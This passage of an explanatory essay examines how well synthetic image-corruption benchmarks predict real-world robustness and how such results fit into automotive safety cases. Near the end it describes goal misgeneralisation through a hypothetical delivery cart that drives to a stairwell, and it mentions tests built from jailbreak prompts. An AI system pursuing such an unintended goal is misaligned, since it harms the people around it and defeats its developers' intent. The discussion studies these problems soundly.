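However, the photographs in ImageNetV2 are not degraded, so the weak correlation does not show that simulated blur is a poor guide to real blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested this directly by comparing models' errors on 1,000 blurry photographs, collected from the picture-sharing site Flickr, with their errors on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-50 with different kinds of training. AugMix mixes simple alterations of the training pictures, and DeepAugment distorts the pictures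 by running them through a deliberately disturbed neural network.

| Training | Clean pictures | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Random noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Every method that reduced errors on simulated blur also reduced them on real blur, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both. The combined method slightly raised the error on clean images, so its gain on blurry ones doesn't come from better accuracy in general. But it reduced error by 20 percentage points on simulated blur and only seven on real blur. A developer could use the simulated test to choose among these models, but would overestimate how many mistakes the choice prevents.

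Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic tests, which seems too strong. The blur experiment covers only one kind of real corruption, and with 1,000 photographs each error rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Their other data also show limits to the benefit. They trained models to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the US, Mexico and Canada. The ordinary model got 27.2% of new pictures from those countries wrong, and 28.6% when an older camera had taken them. On pictures from France it got 56.7% wrong, and none of the four special training methods brought that below 55%. Corrupting pictures of North American shopfronts does not teach a model what French ones look like.

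Training of this kind did help with drawings, toys and other depictions of familiar objects, reducing the error on one such set from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues also analysed that set and credit the combined method with 11.2 points of effective robustness, so the two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Corruption tests seem to predict performance fairly well on real blur and perhaps on unfamiliar textures, but poorly on unfamiliar places.

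A simulation can also leave out the part of a corruption that matters most for safety. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, object that ImageNet-C treats a picture as a flat surface. They built 20 corruptions, most of which use the layout of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = e^(−β·d(x))

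Real fog adds its own light to an image and blocks more of the light from objects that are farther away. If the fog's thickness, β, is 0.03 per metre, 74% of the light from a pedestrian 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 17% of the light from one 60 metres away. ImageNet-C adds fog to images without accounting for distance, so a detector could do well on them and still miss distant pedestrians, who are the ones a car has the most time to brake for.

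Kar and colleagues found that existing methods of robust training helped with these corruptions, but models still performed far worse than on clean pictures. When they applied some of the new corruptions to ImageNet, the general trends matched those on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For instance, adding DeepAugment to AugMix improved results much more on ImageNet-C than on the new set. To check realism, they compared their out-of-focus pictures with 200 made in Adobe After Effects, a professional effects program. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for the ordinary simulated blur. This check still compared two simulations, because labelled photographs of real damage are scarce.

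How well a corruption test predicts robustness to natural changes also depends on which corruptions it includes. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, and built thousands of tests from random selections of them. They compared the accuracy that models lost on each test with the accuracy the same models lost on natural test sets. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, the average correlation was 0.70 when a test's six corruptions came from two categories and 0.76 when they came from all six. With 18 corruptions from all six categories, it was 0.80. These results suggest that a varied list of corruptions predicts more than a long list of similar ones. The correlations are not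 comparable with the 0.24 reported by Taori and colleagues, who first subtracted each model's expected accuracy.

### Training that resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that a developer can follow this rule and still prepare a model for the test. They trained small classifiers on pictures altered in various ways other than motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Training on colour changes did not help, but training on geometric changes helped a lot, apparently because several shifted copies of a picture laid over each other look like a blur.

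To measure the resemblance, they described each alteration by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a neural network, written f. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

d = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

where A is a large sample of the alterations that the training method produces, and E[f(c)] is the average for the test corruption c. The minimum means that only the closest alteration counts, however rare it is. Mintun and colleagues chose it because a network that trained on a mixture of blurred and noisy pictures did well on noise until the share of noisy ones was almost zero.

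Mintun and colleagues calculated the distance between the altered pictures used in 512 training methods and each of the 15 standard corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods whose altered pictures resembled the test corruption usually led to fewer mistakes on it. The researchers then built a new set of corruptions designed to be unlike the standard ones. Methods meant to improve robustness did significantly worse on the new set, although some still beat ordinary training. This is still a concern because *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes altering training pictures in this way as a dominant direction in corruption research.

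Models trained on pictures from the web may already have seen the kinds of corruption used in tests, even if no developer added them to the training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage like those in ImageNet-C were easy to find in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) had raised the same concern about CLIP and similar models. If a tiny share of noisy pictures is enough, as in the mixture experiment, then a few foggy photographs in every thousand could make fog familiar to a model. Li and colleagues did not measure how many such pictures there are, or how much scores would drop if they were removed.

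Li and colleagues built a test from six distortions that they expected to be rare on the web. One replaces parts of the picture with similarly coloured tiles of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third redraws it as bent vertical lines. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even at high severity, but on the new test it fell much further and varied more between models. The distorted pictures still contained usable information, since training one large model on the same distortions raised its accuracy from 25% to 67% on the stickers and from 51% to 94% on the vertical lines.

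The comparison with people partly answers the worry about exposure. Nineteen volunteers classified the distorted pictures, and the best models matched or beat the best volunteers on most distortions. The models had probably not seen these distortions before, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain their progress. The models also made different mistakes from the volunteers, so a person checking pictures by eye may not guess which ones a model will get wrong.

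Artificial corruptions, such as a mosaic of other pictures, test how a model handles surprises better than realistic ones do, but no car will ever encounter them, and they are a worse measure of how the model handles fog. Prior exposure to a corruption is acceptable to a safety engineer, because a detector that has learned to find pedestrians in fog by training on thousands of foggy streets is safer in fog. But that result isn't evidence about how the detector handles smoke, or a scratched lens that nobody thought to include.

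### What an average counts

A single average score treats all mistakes as equally serious. On ImageNet-C, mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier counts against a model as much as failing to recognise an ambulance.

The average also gives some conditions more influence than others, even though the formula weights them equally. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures how much training on one corruption helps with another. Suppose an ordinary model keeps 40% of its clean accuracy on blurred images. Training on noise raises that to 60%, and training on blur raises it to 90%, so noise training achieves 20 of the possible 50 points, or 0.4 of the possible gain. If blur training achieves 0.6 of the possible gain on noisy images, the overlap between the two corruptions is the average, 0.5. A score of 1 means that training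 on either corruption works as well as training on the other.

Eight of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C (the three noises, four blurs and pixelation) overlap heavily, so a developer who tries to improve the average gets most of the improvement from that group. DeepAugment reduced ResNet-50's average corruption error by 22 points on those eight, but by only ten on the other seven.

Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that did not overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edges of the picture, and the other covers part of it with a plain square, much as mud on the lens would. Three of the four supposedly robust models they tested did worse on both than the ordinary ResNet-50. With the square, DeepAugment's corruption error was 72, against 63 for the ordinary model. Choosing DeepAugment for a car because of its ImageNet-C score would therefore have made the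 car worse at handling mud on the lens.

A fixed average also leaves out everything that turns a mistake into harm. The earlier estimate of dangerous misses can be extended to several conditions and to the harm each miss does:

Risk = Σ_c n_c · m_c · b_c · h_c

For each condition c, n_c is the number of pedestrians the car encounters, m_c is the share the detector misses, b_c is the share of those misses that no fallback catches, and h_c is the average harm from an uncaught miss. A corruption test estimates only m_c. The invented figures below compare two detectors, A and B, assuming every uncaught miss does the same harm.

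| Condition | Encounters | A misses | B misses | Misses no fallback catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise at night | 3,000 | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Motion blur | 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Fog | 500 | 8% | 6% | 30% |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 12% | 4% | 50% |

Detector B is the safer choice, even though A has a lower average miss rate (6% against 6.5%) and misses fewer pedestrians when the results are weighted by encounters (240 against 390). Many of A's misses happen in low sun, when the driver can't see well either. The fallbacks fail to catch 76 of A's misses, compared with 45 of B's.

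The average does not show that, which is another reason to report each condition separately. A corruption test can provide the separate miss rates in the table.

### Test results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, helps carmakers build the part of that argument about hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a working camera cannot see into a low sun. Engineers first describe where and when the car will drive. They then look for triggering conditions, circumstances that can cause hazardous behaviour, before they improve the design, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

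Such restrictions can change which detector is better. If the maker of the car in the table switches off automated driving whenever the sun is low, A leaves 16 uncaught misses in the other three conditions and B leaves 25. This makes A the safer detector, although neither detector's test results have changed. The conclusion also depends on the car recognising low sun in time, which has to be tested separately.

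The standard also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Corruption tests mostly help with the known ones, because someone has to think of a corruption, such as fog, before it can be tested. Engineers look for unknown scenarios by driving many kilometres on real roads, among other methods, and can then add what they find to the tests. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks, and carmakers have a separate one for cybersecurity.

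Even for known conditions, a miss rate from simulated pictures should not go into the risk formula uncorrected. If the simulated gain is three times the real one, as it was for blur in the best case above, the formula will underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer can correct the rate by photographing some real examples of each condition and comparing the results, then use the simulation for variations that would be expensive to photograph.

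Corruption tests usually damage a finished picture and give it directly to the model, so they measure the model's robustness rather than the whole system's. In a car, the damage may happen at the lens or the sensor, and the camera's software then adjusts the exposure, removes noise and compresses the result. Those steps can matter as much as the corruption, as JPEG compression did in Ford and colleagues' noise experiments.

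After the model processes the images, other software may combine results from several frames, compare them with radar and decide whether to brake. This software can compensate for a weak detector, or make a good one less useful by ignoring a pedestrian who appears in only a few frames. To meet Leveson's objection to judging components alone, a manufacturer has to test the assembled car as well as the model, for instance by putting real dirt on the lens or feeding simulated sensor data through the complete system. Such tests cost more, so component tests remain useful for deciding what to try on the whole car.

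### Is it only a measure of capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raise a different kind of doubt. They worry that developers can present general progress as progress on safety, because many supposed safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. To check, they gave language models 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the scores so that every test counted equally and arranged them in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first principal component, PC₁, is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

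capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

Among the 26 models trained for conversation, the capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, with safety scored so that higher is better. A value near 100% means that more capable models almost always do better on the safety test. They treat values below 40% as low, and note that the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability.

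| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that an earlier model got wrong | 97.9% |
| AdvGLUE: language tasks with typing errors, swapped words and other changes | 65.5% |
| Prompts people wrote to get around safety training | −31.4% |
| Step-by-step attacks on ImageNet pictures | −41.8% |

ImageNet-A was once a test of unusual weaknesses, but its results now nearly duplicate ordinary accuracy scores. The figure for attacks is negative because the more accurate of the 63 image classifiers compared tended to resist attacks less well. This may not apply to ordinary models, since all 63 had undergone adversarial training, which often improves resistance to attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images.

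Early corruption research proposed measures that control for capability, such as the relative corruption error. Ren and colleagues, who did not measure ImageNet-C themselves, write that later work "drifted away from these metrics" towards ones that reward better models in general.

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists clean accuracy and mean corruption error on ImageNet-C for 23 models trained, directly or through another model, on very large image collections. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 85%, which is high by the standard of *Safetywashing*. It is still about 75% with relative corruption error, which adjusts for clean errors, so this adjustment doesn't separate corruption robustness from clean accuracy.

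Models with similar clean accuracy can still differ in how well they handle corrupted images. Two of the 23 models, BEiTv2-B and a version of ViT-L/14, have clean accuracies of 86.1% and 86.3%, but their mean corruption errors are 37.5% and 48.3%. A buyer who compared only clean accuracy would miss that the ViT-L/14 model makes far more mistakes on corrupted images. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the more accurate commercial models also lost about as much accuracy under heavy image noise as the others.

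The best reply to Ren and colleagues is that a property can correlate with capability and still be necessary for safety. Their analysis is mainly about where researchers should spend their effort. If larger models will cope with blur anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain, as they recommend. But someone deciding whether to let a particular car drive in fog needs to know whether its detector finds enough pedestrians, regardless of whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger model. The car may also have to use a small model that runs quickly on its own hardware, even if the largest models handle fog well.

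Controlling for capability can even favour the more dangerous model. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on nearly identical frames from videos. On one set of frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected for their level of ability, so they counted as more robust. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version.

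This reply supports corruption testing, but not the claim that a developer has made special progress on safety because its newest model handles noise better. To support that claim, the developer would have to show that robustness improved more than greater capability alone would explain. For example, it could compare two versions of the same model that differ only in the safety measure.

### Wrong goals and harmful uses

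In a corruption test, the tester decides which answers are correct for a given task and counts how many the system still gets right when the input is corrupted. A good result therefore doesn't show whether the system is trying to do the right thing.

Suppose developers train a delivery cart in a building where the parcel room always has a red door, then move it to a building where the red door leads to a stairwell. The cart may recognise the door through dust, glare and a scratched lens, and still drive to the top of the stairs. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the goal its developers intended does not. Better vision would make the cart reach the stairwell more reliably. Adding fog to the test pictures would not reveal the problem, because the cart identifies the red door correctly every time.

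Testers can narrow this gap by counting harmful behaviour instead of wrong answers, as the study of noisy pictures and toxic replies did. They will still detect only the harm they have thought to count. Good behaviour on noisy pictures also doesn't show that a model will behave well when an attacker chooses the picture.

A system can also cause harm by doing what a malicious user wants. Ren and colleagues tested language models for knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and gave higher scores to models that showed less of it. These scores had correlations of −81% to −88% with capability, so more capable models usually showed more of this knowledge. Greater capability may make a model both better at reading corrupted inputs and more useful to someone planning an attack.

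Robustness can make harmful applications work better. Taori and colleagues warn that more reliable machine learning could enable widespread surveillance or autonomous weapons. Face-recognition systems may currently fail on grainy footage of a crowd at night, which gives people some protection from being recognised. A model that copes with noise and darkness removes some of that protection. The same improvement could help either a rescue drone or an armed drone find someone in smoke. Taori and colleagues conclude that these risks call for careful regulation, but a regulator could not use a corruption score to determine whether a model was meant for rescue or attack.
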